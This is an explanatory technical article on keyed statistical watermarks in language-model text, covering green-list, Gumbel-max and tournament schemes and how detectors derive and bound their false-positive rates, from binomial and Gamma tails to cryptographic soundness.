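# False-positive guarantees of cryptographic text watermark detectors and what erodes them

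## How a keyed text watermark is written and read

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. The company that runs the model produces the pattern with a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can later look for it. The text contains no hidden characters or odd spacing, and a reader without the key sees ordinary prose. A detector is a program that measures how well a text's words agree with the key and reports a watermark when the agreement is too close to attribute to chance. Occasionally, a paragraph that a person wrote without the model happens to fit the key, and the detector flags it. Unlike with most methods for recognising machine text, a statistician can calculate how often this should happen before running the detector on any human writing.

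Google has built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini models, and Anthropic now marks much of Claude's text with a version of the same method (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). OpenAI offered its own design, textGrain, to developers in October 2026 and said it would begin watermarking ChatGPT text in the European Union within weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

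### Tokens, keys and contexts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The computer then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that has reached "cold and". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely. It hardly matters which of the two appears, and a random number determines the choice.

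A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The operator picks a key once and keeps it secret. At each step, a pseudorandom function takes the key and the context (the last few tokens) and returns a value for each candidate token. The same key and context always give the same values, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the key can feasibly tell them from random ones. Designs differ in how much context they use. The basic scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses only the previous token. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) uses four or five tokens, including the candidate itself.

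The context has to come from the text itself because the detector has no access to the prompt or the model (MIT lecture notes, 2026). With only the key, it can go through any text, recompute the value each token had in its context, and check whether the values are suspiciously high.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral's account of its own watermark, explains the principle with coin flips. Suppose a secret number drives a generator of heads and tails. Anyone who knows the number can replay the flips, which look fair to everyone else. A fair coin would match 12 replayed flips with probability 2⁻¹², or 1 in 4,096. A false-positive guarantee for text uses the same calculation, although text is much messier than coin flips.

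### Three families of watermark

Google DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, splits a typical scheme into a random seed generator, a sampling algorithm that uses the seed to pick the next token, and a scoring function for the detector. The families below differ mainly in how they sample and score.

In a green-list watermark, the easiest kind to picture, the key and context divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list at each step. In the "hard" version of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the model may only pick green tokens. This rule is simple but sometimes absurd, because "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack", where it is almost always the next word. Their "soft" version adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before the scores become probabilities, which multiplies the weight of green tokens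 by e^δ. With δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4. If "Obama" had a probability of 99% and landed on the red list, it would still come up at least 93% of the time. Between two equally likely words, one green and one red, the green one would win about 88% of the time. The boost therefore distorts the model's probabilities somewhat. The detector counts green tokens.

Gumbel-max sampling avoids that distortion. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, proposed it in 2022 and calls it the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Each candidate token i has a probability pᵢ from the model and a keyed value rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the rule picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). Say "overcast" has probability 0.6 and value 0.30, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and value 0.70. The results are 0.13 and 0.41, so "grey" wins. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same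 as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If the rᵢ are uniformly random, −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ follows an exponential distribution with rate pᵢ, and the smallest of these values belongs to token i with probability exactly pᵢ. Over many contexts the model therefore keeps its own probabilities, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. "Grey" contributes 1.2.

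SynthID-Text watermarks text by tournament sampling. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "My favorite tropical fruit is", for which the model gives mango 50%, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%. A two-round tournament starts with four draws from these probabilities, with repeats allowed, such as mango, lychee, papaya and mango. For each round, the key and context assign every token a g-value of 0 or 1. Suppose that in round one mango and papaya have 1 and lychee has 0, so mango beats lychee. Papaya ties with the other mango and wins a coin toss. In round two papaya has 1 and mango has 0, so the model writes "papaya". The detector later finds two ones for this token, where unmarked text would average one. How much a single round raises the average depends on C, the probability that two draws are the same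 token. The winner has a 1 with probability 1/2 if the draws are the same and 3/4 if they differ, which gives (3 − C)/4 overall. In the fruit example C is 0.365, so the winner of a first-round match has a 1 with probability 0.66. SynthID-Text usually uses 30 rounds.

textGrain borrows from two of these designs. In the account of Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, it divides the vocabulary into blocks, much as a green list does, and scores the blocks with keyed Gumbel values. Under pure Gumbel-max the key and context fix the next token completely, so that one prompt tends to produce one answer. textGrain sets a budget for how much of the randomness the key may take over and leaves the rest to ordinary chance. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical paper, gave a simplified example to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. The model is evenly split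 between "warm" and "cold". Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys the split is still even, but under any one key there is a tilt for a detector to find.

### One sentence with a green list

In this example, the sentence is "The ferry left late because fog covered the harbour", each word is one token, the context is the preceding token, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and δ = 2.

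The model has written "because". It gives "fog" 40%, "rain" 40% and "strikes" 20%. The key and the context "because" put "fog" on the green list and the other two on the red. The boost lifts "fog" to 83%, and the draw picks it. Two steps later the context is "covered", and "the" is red. But "the" was so much likelier than anything else that it comes up regardless. The finished sentence looks like this to someone with the key:

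| Context | The | ferry | left | late | because | fog | covered | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | ferry | left | late | because | fog | covered | the | harbour |
| List | green | green | green | green | green | green | red | green |

Each column is a scored pair, a context and the token that follows it. The detector rebuilds the eight green lists from the key and finds seven green tokens. If a person had written the same nine words without knowing the key, each pair would be green with probability one half, and the chance of seven or more greens in eight would be 9/256, about 3.5%.

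The randomness in that figure belongs to the key. The sentence stays as it is; under another key the colours would come out differently, perhaps with three greens, perhaps with five. So the calculation requires no theory of how people write about ferries, only that the writer's words have nothing to do with the key. (It also requires that the eight colours behave like separate coin tosses, which they do here because no pair occurs twice.)

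A detector that flagged text on this evidence would flag about one unmarked sentence in 28. Marked and unmarked text quickly become easier to tell apart as the text gets longer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a marked passage of 36 tokens, written with green lists that cover a quarter of the vocabulary. Nine green tokens would be expected by chance. The passage has 28, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a count in unmarked text at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

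### Detection as a hypothesis test

Watermark detection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the default assumption that the evidence has to overturn, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues word theirs as "The text sequence is generated with no knowledge of the red list rule." This describes unmarked text, whether a person or another company's model wrote it. The detector reduces the text to a score, here the number of green tokens. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, which is 3.5% for the ferry sentence. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the text is unmarked, it cannot by itself give the probability that the text is unmarked or that a person wrote it.

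The threshold is the score or p-value at which the detector declares a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues state theirs in standard deviations. For a text of T scored tokens, g of them green, with a share γ of the vocabulary on each green list, they compute

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

and declare a watermark when z exceeds 4. Their figure for the chance of a false positive at that threshold, 3 × 10⁻⁵ or about 1 in 33,000, comes from the bell curve that approximates the green count of unmarked text. At γ = ½ a text needs at least 16 tokens to get as far as 4, even if every one of them is green.

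A false positive is an unmarked text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a marked text that it misses. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In a trial with about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens each, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% at a threshold of z = 4, so the false-negative rate was 1.6%. The false-positive rate follows from how the key scatters its values and does not depend on the model, whereas the false-negative rate depends on the model, the subject, the length of the text and any later editing. In OpenAI's figures for textGrain, which Rijo reports, the target false-positive rate is 1% throughout, but the detector caught about 95% of psychology passages at 400 tokens and only about 80% at 200.

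### Detectors that judge style

Most software sold for detecting AI text, including Pangram's, has no key and examines the writing itself. These programs are classifiers, trained on many human and machine texts to learn which features separate the two. Anthropic mentions that such tools can pick up on AI prose's frequent use of "this isn't X, it's Y" constructions and overuse of the word "quietly".

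The false-positive rate of an AI classifier can only be found by measurement. Wang (2025), in *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, tells students that these classifiers "do not quite work", though some may work well. Language models learned to write from people, so people can end up writing like them, some more than others. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, notes that a human is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark. A classifier also has no random key to make its errors independent of the writer. A rate measured on newspaper articles may therefore be quite wrong for legal contracts or for essays by people writing in their second language, and no theorem limits the difference.

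One clear advantage of classifiers is that they can be used on text from any model. A keyed detector detects only the output of generators that share its key. Anthropic's key cannot detect text from another company's model, so a negative result with it does not show that a person wrote the text.

### Impossible, bounded and rare

Calling a false-positive rate "guaranteed" makes it easy to confuse three claims: that false positives cannot happen, that their probability has a proven upper limit, and that they were rare in a test.

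No useful watermark detector can make false positives impossible. A person can type anything a model can write, and a detector that flags the model's text must also flag identical text from a person. Sixteen green tokens in a row have a probability of 1 in 65,536 in unmarked text, so a service that checks millions of texts will encounter such runs. Cryptographers require the probability of a false alarm to be "negligible", which is a very strong upper bound but does not mean zero.

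A proved bound covers even untested texts, as long as its conditions hold. Mistral's detector, for example, calculates p-values with a conservative formula, backed by proofs that the company checked by computer. For such a bound to hold, the writer must know nothing about the key, and the scores must behave as the proof assumes.

A test only estimates a detector's false-positive rate, and only for the kind of text sampled. If a detector raises no false alarm on 1,000 human essays, the test still cannot rule out a true rate of 0.3% with much confidence, because that rate would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Google's headline result for SynthID-Text, also a measurement, was that it detected 85% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment used 10,000 unmarked texts, all 400 tokens long and all from one model answering one set of questions. But a test runs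 the actual detector, so it can reveal bugs that a proof about coin tosses cannot, such as a programmer counting the same token twice.

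## How the score of unmarked text gets a known distribution

The figure of 3.5% for the ferry sentence came from treating eight colours as eight separate coin tosses. The same reasoning works for the other watermarks too, and it is easiest to follow if one pictures the keyed function as an enormous table. The table has a row for every possible context and a column for every token, and each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that someone has filled the cells with truly random numbers, drawn independently of each other. (A real detector computes the cells from a short key with a pseudorandom function, which adds a very small error under the usual cryptographic assumption.)

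### A fixed text and a random key

Each scored pair in a text corresponds to one cell of the table, with the context giving the row and the token giving the column. If the text existed before anyone filled in the table, and its T pairs are all different, the detector reads T different cells containing independent random numbers. The text determines which cells the detector reads but has no effect on the numbers in them. Any two such texts with the same number of distinct pairs therefore have exactly the same distribution of scores, whatever their content.

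This gives the per-text guarantee that a randomly drawn key flags any fixed text with at most the stated probability. To set a rate of 1%, a statistician finds the score that random numbers reach 1% of the time for a given number of pairs and uses it as the threshold for every text with that many pairs. The guarantee also holds for a text picked at random, for instance from the web, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the table. A random key flags each candidate with probability at most 1%, so the average over the candidates is also at most 1%.

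The score of human-written text can have a known distribution even when the writing is predictable. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual assumptions as two "working hypotheses". The first is that the keyed values behave like independent random draws, unaffected by the tokens before them. The second is that a person's next token is independent of the keyed value at that position, given everything that came earlier. The paper gives two reasons for the second hypothesis, that nobody can match the keyed values without the key and that human writing is "intrinsically random". The first reason is enough, and the other seems weaker. Someone who copies out the alphabet is completely predictable, but the letters are still independent of a key that the copyist has never seen.

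The 1% is a share of possible keys. Once the operator has chosen a key, the score of a given text never changes, and running the detector again cannot give a different answer. (Nor does the 1% automatically equal the share of human texts that one key in daily use will flag.)

With green lists, the colours of two token pairs can be slightly dependent. If the context is one token and a text contains both "the ferry" and "the harbour", the two pairs take their colours from the same list. Exactly half the vocabulary is on that list, so if "ferry" is green, "harbour" is slightly less likely to be green. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance that both are green is 0.249995 instead of 0.25, which makes no practical difference.

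### Three null distributions

The distribution of a score in unmarked text is its null distribution. For a green list it is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. If the green lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary, a text with g green tokens has the p-value

P(G ≥ g) = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = g to T,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of T. For seven greens in eight with γ = ½, this is the 9/256 of the ferry sentence. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, write the same sum as a regularised incomplete beta function, I_γ(g, T − g + 1), which standard software can evaluate even when the probability is tiny.

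In Gumbel-max sampling, the detector reads the number u in each cell and adds up −ln(1 − u). This quantity exceeds x when u exceeds 1 − e⁻ˣ, and a uniform u does so with probability e⁻ˣ. Each term therefore follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum S of T such terms follows the Gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1, whose mean and variance are both T. Its tail is

P(S ≥ s) = e⁻ˢ (1 + s + s²/2! + … + sᵀ⁻¹/(T − 1)!).

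For a single pair, 1 − u is a p-value, because unmarked text gets a number of at least u with probability 1 − u. Bahri and Wieting observe that the Gumbel-max score adds up the negative logarithms of these one-token p-values. Statisticians have long pooled independent tests this way, using Fisher's method.

A tournament with m rounds gives each pair m separate g-values. In unmarked text, all mT of them are fair coin tosses, so the number of ones is again binomial. The simplest detector for SynthID-Text uses the mean score, which is the share of ones. For a false-positive rate of ε, Omidi and colleagues derive the threshold

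½ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / (2√(mT)),

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability ε. For 1% it is 2.33. A text of 200 tokens scored over 30 rounds has 6,000 g-values, and the threshold is 51.5% ones. At 400 tokens it falls to 51.1%. The formula is an approximation, but a good one at such rates, since it sums thousands of symmetric coin tosses. If the designer uses g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of zeros and ones, √12 takes the place of the 2.

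Turning scores into p-values also makes texts of different lengths comparable. A Gumbel-max sum of 150 is ordinary for 150 pairs but extremely rare for 100. Bahri and Wieting pooled texts of 25 to 250 tokens and measured how often a marked text outranked an unmarked one. For the same watermark, this happened 71.7% of the time with the raw sum and 97.9% of the time with the Gamma p-value.

### Exact tails and the bell curve

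Many detectors use a z-test instead of these formulas, approximating the null distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance. The error this introduces depends on the watermark and on how rare a score must be to cross the threshold.

Suppose a text has 200 distinct pairs, half the vocabulary is green, and 128 of the tokens are green. Chance would produce 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 28/7.07, about 3.96. The bell curve gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the exact binomial gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 1 in 22,000. The two are close because the binomial is symmetric when half the vocabulary is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe 128 as the threshold for z = 4 in passages of this length, but 128 falls just short and a text needs 129. The exact chance of at least 129 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the 3 × 10⁻⁵ they quote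 for their rule.

The normal approximation is less accurate for Gumbel-max. The sum of 100 scores from unmarked text has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, so a total of 150 gives z = 5. The normal approximation puts the probability of a total at least that high at about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the exact Gamma tail is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, some twenty times larger. An exponential score can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so a few high scores can raise the total a long way, and the distribution of the sum is still slightly skewed at 100 tokens. The skew matters little at a threshold that the approximation puts at 1%, where the true false-positive rate is 1.4%, but a threshold that it puts at 1 in 100,000 has a true rate of about 7 in 100,000.

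The distribution of the green-token count is also skewed when the green list covers less than half the vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a marked passage with 28 green tokens out of 36 at γ = ¼. The exact binomial tail is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly 800 times as large. Either value is small enough to flag the text, but quoting the smaller one overstates the strength of the evidence.

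Fernandez and colleagues checked the two kinds of test on real writing. They noted that earlier papers had measured false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts, far too few to test a rate of 1 in 100,000. They took 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages, cut each to 256 tokens and scored it under ten keys, which gave a million results for each combination of watermark and context length. The green lists covered a quarter of the vocabulary.

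The z-tests flagged far more texts than their stated rates allowed. Longer contexts reduced the excess, but Fernandez and colleagues concluded that reliable p-values would require contexts much longer than eight tokens. The bell-curve approximation can explain only part of the excess. With 256 distinct pairs and γ = ¼, a z-test set to a false-positive rate of 1 in a million has a true rate of about 3.5 in a million at every context length. Longer contexts must therefore reduce the excess mostly by making repeated pairs rarer.

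The exact tests narrowed the gap between the measured rates and the formulas, but the two agreed only when the detector also skipped pairs it had already scored. Even then, a variant that uses no context produced slightly too many false positives. Fernandez and colleagues report close to perfect control even below 1 in a million, but the data can barely confirm this, because a million results should contain only one false positive at that rate. They should contain ten at a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is a more serious check. At much lower rates, confidence in the exact tests has to come from the derivation.

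### Scoring a text again under fresh keys

For some scores, the distribution on unmarked text has no convenient formula. The watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence, without using the preceding tokens. The detector has no record of which stretch of the sequence produced a text, or of whether someone has since deleted a few words, so it compares blocks of the text with every stretch and keeps the best match. The best of many overlapping comparisons is bound to look like a good match even when the text is unmarked, and it is hard to calculate how good a match to expect by chance.

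Kuditipudi and colleagues get the answer by simulation. The detector scores the text under the real key, draws n fresh keys in the same way as the original, and scores the same text under each of them. If k of the fresh keys fit at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

If the text is independent of the real key, the real key is equally likely to hold any rank, from best fit to worst, among the n + 1 random keys. The p-value is therefore equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. If scores can tie, counting ties against the real key makes the p-value slightly too large, which can only lower the false-positive rate.

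With n fresh keys, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however strong the watermark. With 99 fresh keys, a text that fits the real key best gets a p-value of 0.01. Leaving out the 1 in the numerator would give zero, which is wrong because unmarked text also fits the real key best one time in a hundred. A p-value of one in a million requires 999,999 fresh keys. This takes a lot of computation in the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, where the computation for each score grows with the length of the text, the length of the secret sequence and the square of the block length.

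The method works with almost any score and doesn't require the pairs to be independent. A phrase that occurs five times in the text also occurs five times under every fresh key, so repetition inflates all the scores alike. The method requires only that the real key was drawn at random in the same way as the others and that the text is independent of that key.

It matters that the keys vary and the text stays the same. When Bahri and Wieting tested this scheme against their own, they saved time by keeping the secret sequence fixed and computing 5,000 reference scores from snippets of news text. The randomness then came from the text instead of the key, so the resulting p-values are only trustworthy for text that resembles the snippets.

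### Pivotal statistics

Li and colleagues based a general theory on a property shared by green colours, Gumbel-max numbers and g-values. In principle, the most powerful test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the joint probability of the text and the keyed values if the text is marked, divided by their joint probability if it is not. To compute this ratio, the detector would need the model's probabilities at every step, which depend on a prompt it doesn't have.

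A detector can use a pivotal statistic, which is a quantity computed from a token and its keyed values whose distribution in unmarked text is the same whatever probabilities produced the token. The Gumbel-max number u is pivotal because it is uniform in unmarked text whether the writer had fifty plausible words to choose from or only one. A detector that uses only u loses information, but it can set its false-positive rate without a model of language.

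A statistic can be pivotal and still be useless. The keyed values on their own, without the token, have a known distribution, but they have the same one in marked text. A useful pivot has to shift when the watermark is present. For Gumbel-max, the probability that the chosen token's number is at most r in marked text is

Σ pᵢ r^(1/pᵢ), summed over all tokens i,

where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i. If two tokens have probability ½ each, this comes to r². Half of the chosen tokens then have numbers above 0.71, where unmarked text has its midpoint at 0.5. If one token has probability 1, the formula gives r, which is the same as for unmarked text, and there is nothing to detect.

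The designer of a detector can apply any function h to the pivot and add up the results. As long as h was fixed without looking at the keyed values, the null distribution of the sum is computable. The choice of h then affects only how many marked texts the detector misses. For long texts, Li and colleagues suggest the threshold

n · E₀[h] + Φ⁻¹(1 − α) · √(n · Var₀[h]),

where n is the number of tokens, α the false-positive rate, and E₀ and Var₀ the mean and variance in unmarked text. This is the bell curve again, with the same trouble at very low rates. An exact formula is safer where one exists, and simulation is the usual substitute.

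Li and colleagues then looked for the best h. Since the model's probabilities are unknown, they assumed only that every token's probability is at least a chosen margin below 1, and derived the function that performs best in the worst case under that assumption. Aaronson's −ln(1 − u) is not optimal by this standard. In their numerical experiments, the new function was competitive with the existing ones and sometimes missed fewer marked texts.

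### Missing fewer marked texts at the same rate

A goodness-of-fit test examines the whole distribution of a text's keyed values rather than just their sum. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, sorts the values of u and compares the share below each level r with r, the share expected under a uniform distribution. Its score is the largest gap. The test is also sensitive to values that are too low, so it can flag a text that agrees unusually little with the key.

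He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, compared eight such tests with the usual sums, using text from three open models. They left out green lists because a token is either green or not, so the number of green tokens already determines the whole distribution of scores in a text. They set each test's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, using theory or simulation. On 1,000 human texts of 400 tokens, the measured rates ranged from 0.4% to 1.5%. A true rate of 1% should give about ten false positives in such a sample, plus or minus three, so these results are roughly what correct thresholds would produce, but they don't show whether thresholds set for much lower rates would be accurate.

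On unedited marked text, the new tests improved most on the sums at low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. For 400-token Gumbel-max text at temperature 0.3, the best sum missed 15.1% of marked texts, while the chi-squared test, which counts the values in each of several equal bins, missed 2.9%. For SynthID, the miss rate fell from 44.4% to 10.4%. At 200 tokens the advantage was less consistent, and several of the new tests did worse than the sums.

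However, as He and colleagues point out, models repeat themselves more at low temperature, and a repeated pair contributes the same value of u every time. The distribution then develops steps, which a goodness-of-fit test detects. When He and colleagues removed the duplicates, the tests performed about as well as the sums. Some of the tests' extra power therefore comes from counting repeated pairs, which makes the values no longer independent. Repetitive human text also produces steps and could be falsely flagged, but the human texts in the experiment may not have been repetitive enough to reveal this.

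*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) keeps the sum but replaces −ln(1 − u) with 1/√(1 − u), capped at very large values. The new score gives more weight to the occasional token whose u is very close to 1. Lattimore finds the threshold by simulating sums of uniform numbers, which gives exactly the chosen false-positive rate if the keyed values are independent, an assumption he calls not strictly correct. When the model chooses between a near-certain token and an alternative of small probability β, the new test in theory needs a number of tokens roughly proportional to 1/β, ignoring logarithmic factors, while Aaronson's needs 1/β². But in Lattimore's brief trials on real language, the new test did slightly worse than Aaronson's.

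A second proposal in the same paper may be more useful. The detector could weight each token by how much choice the writer probably had, as estimated by a small language model. If the weights depend only on the text, they carry no information about the keyed values of an unmarked text, so the detector can simulate the null distribution for those exact weights and keep its false-positive rate. Poorly estimated weights make the detector miss more watermarked texts but don't cause additional false alarms.

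All these tests fix the length of the text in advance. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) instead uses a running measure of evidence that the detector can check after every token. In a simple version, the detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2u at each token. This factor averages 1 in unmarked text, so the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The detector can therefore stop and declare a watermark as soon as the stake reaches 100, while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. In marked text where the model chooses between two equally likely words at every step, this typically takes about 24 tokens.

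No choice of test can remove a basic limit, which He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derive for detectors that keep their false-positive rate at or below α for every possible source of unmarked text. At most a share α of keys may flag any particular text x. So the probability that a marked model writes x and the detector then flags it cannot exceed α, however often the model writes x. If P(x) is the probability that the marked model produces x, the share of its output that the detector misses is at least

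Σ max(P(x) − α, 0), summed over all texts x.

If a model answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, a detector with α = 1% misses at least 59% + 39% = 98% of the answers. In an open-ended essay of several hundred tokens, any particular wording is far less likely than 1%, so this minimum miss rate drops to zero. He, Liu and their co-authors prove that suitable detectors can reach the minimum, but mostly by showing that such schemes exist for whole texts. A model that writes one token at a time would need an adapted version.

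## What the cryptographic assumption adds: error that is negligible

The null distributions above assume a table of truly random numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of four, this table would have about 3 × 10²³ cells, far too many to store. The key that replaces it is often only 128 bits long. There are far fewer such keys than possible tables, so the numbers can't be truly random. A standard argument from cryptography limits how much this can change the false-positive rate. Cryptographers have also designed detectors with false-positive rates far below 1%, though most need much longer texts.

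### Soundness

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark sound if every text x of feasible length satisfies

Pr[the detector flags x] ≤ negl(λ),

where the probability is over the random choice of key. The security parameter λ is a number that the operator picks when setting up the scheme. It sets the length of the key, and a larger λ should make the key much harder to attack but only slightly slower to use. "Feasible length" means at most some polynomial in λ. The expression negl(λ) stands for a negligible function, one that eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and every other such fraction as λ grows. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, while 1/λ³ and a constant 1% are not.

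A negligible function must eventually fall below every inverse polynomial in λ, but it can be larger than one at a given key length. At λ = 40, the negligible function (4/5)^λ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, while 1/λ³, which isn't negligible, is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. A detector that flagged every text for all λ up to 1,000 could still be sound by this definition. Soundness therefore implies that "we will never see a false-positive detection", as Christ and colleagues explain it, only if the bound is tiny at the key length in use.

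The definition of soundness fixes the text before the key is drawn, so it guarantees a very small error for each text. The reverse order would require a key that never flags any unmarked text, which no useful detector can have.

### The replacement argument

A test of a pseudorandom function queries either the function under a random key or a truly random function. It can submit any inputs but receives only the outputs, and then it answers "keyed" or "random". Its distinguishing advantage, ε, is the difference between the probabilities that it answers "keyed" in the two cases. The assumption is that ε is negligible for every efficient test.

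This assumption limits false positives because the detector itself can serve as the test:

1. Take any text x. Run the detector on x, but whenever it needs a keyed value, get the value from the box. Answer "keyed" if the detector flags the text.
2. If the box contains a random function, the test answers "keyed" with probability p₀, the ideal error calculated from the null distribution.
3. If the box contains the keyed function, the test is simply running the real detector. It answers "keyed" with probability p, the real error for this text.
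4. The advantage of the test is therefore the gap between p and p₀. Detectors run quickly, so this is an efficient test, and the assumption limits its advantage to ε.

It follows that

p ≤ p₀ + ε.

If a detector designed for a 1% false-positive rate flagged a particular text under 1.1% of keys, anyone could use that text to distinguish the function from a random one with an advantage of 0.001. For a standard function such as AES, cryptographers would consider this a serious break.

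The argument holds only if the detector uses the key solely through the pseudorandom function and the text existed before the key. Christ and colleagues use the same replacement to prove their other two properties, that the detector catches marked text and that nobody can notice the watermark without the key.

When a watermark combines several cryptographic components, the security proof replaces each in turn with an ideal version, and each replacement can add a small term to the bound. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes detection keys that work only on certain kinds of text, so a conference could let each area chair check submissions in one subject. The scheme combines a pseudorandom function whose keys can be restricted, a pseudorandom generator and a pseudorandom code. Its soundness has to hold even against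 someone who has a key for a different subject.

### How large the two terms are

For a detector with a 1% threshold, p₀ is 0.01. Nobody has proved a value for ε, or even that pseudorandom functions exist, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that the 2¹²⁸ keys behave like 2¹²⁸ independently drawn random tables. The share of keys that flag a given text is then like the result of a poll of 2¹²⁸ people, with a standard error of

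√(0.01 × 0.99 / 2¹²⁸) ≈ 5 × 10⁻²¹.

There are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, and even the worst of them would probably be off by less than 10⁻¹⁸, so practically all of the error comes from the threshold. A 256-bit key would make the second term even smaller, but the total would still be 1%. The replacement argument also gives p ≥ p₀ − ε, so a 1% detector can't have negligible error however strong its cryptography is.

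*LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Abdalla and Vershynin, 2025) removes the cryptographic term completely by using a key as long as the text, with a fresh random colouring of the vocabulary for every position. The detector scores each token +1 or −1 by its colour and flags a text of N tokens if the average score is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where δ is any false-positive rate the operator chooses. At 200 tokens and δ = 1%, the favoured colour has to appear on at least 60.7% of tokens. For δ = 2⁻¹²⁸, it has to appear on at least 97.1% of tokens in a 200-token text, but only 64.9% in a 2,000-token text. A smaller error therefore requires a longer text or a stronger watermark.

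The key length sets a lower limit on the false-positive probability. If even one of the 2¹²⁸ keys flags a text, a randomly chosen key flags it with probability at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This limit applies to at least one text for every detector that recognises any marked text.

### Raising the threshold with the key length

For the error to be negligible, the threshold has to become stricter as λ grows. Christ and colleagues begin with a simple scheme in which a stricter threshold requires far more computation. The model writes a complete answer, the pseudorandom function turns it into b bits, and the model starts over unless all the bits are zero. The detector checks whether a text gives b zeros, which happens for unmarked text with probability 2^(−b). An error of 1 in 1,024 requires about a thousand drafts per answer, and one in a million requires about a million. Since the generator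 has to run in a reasonable time, b can grow only like the logarithm of λ, so the error is never negligible. Christ and colleagues call such a scheme "weakly sound".

Their main scheme marks the text one bit at a time. It writes each token as a string of bits (17 for GPT-4, whose vocabulary has 100,277 tokens). The model picks the opening bits with ordinary randomness until they contain λ bits of entropy, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. The opening is then almost certainly unique to that answer. For each later bit, the pseudorandom function takes the opening and the bit's position and returns a number between 0 and 1. The model writes a 1 if this number is at most the model's probability of a 1. Because the position is part of the input, a repeated phrase gets new numbers each time.

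The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every possibility. Each time, it scores the n remaining bits much as a Gumbel-max detector would, with an average of 1 per bit in unmarked text, and flags the text if the total exceeds

n + λ√n.

The standard deviation of the total is √n, so the threshold is λ standard deviations above the mean. Christ and colleagues show that, for each possible opening, unmarked text exceeds the threshold with probability at most (4/5)^λ. A text of L bits has at most L possible openings, so the ideal error is at most L(4/5)^λ, which is negligible. For 200 tokens, or 3,400 bits, the bound is 45% at λ = 40, which is too high to be useful, but about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ at λ = 128.

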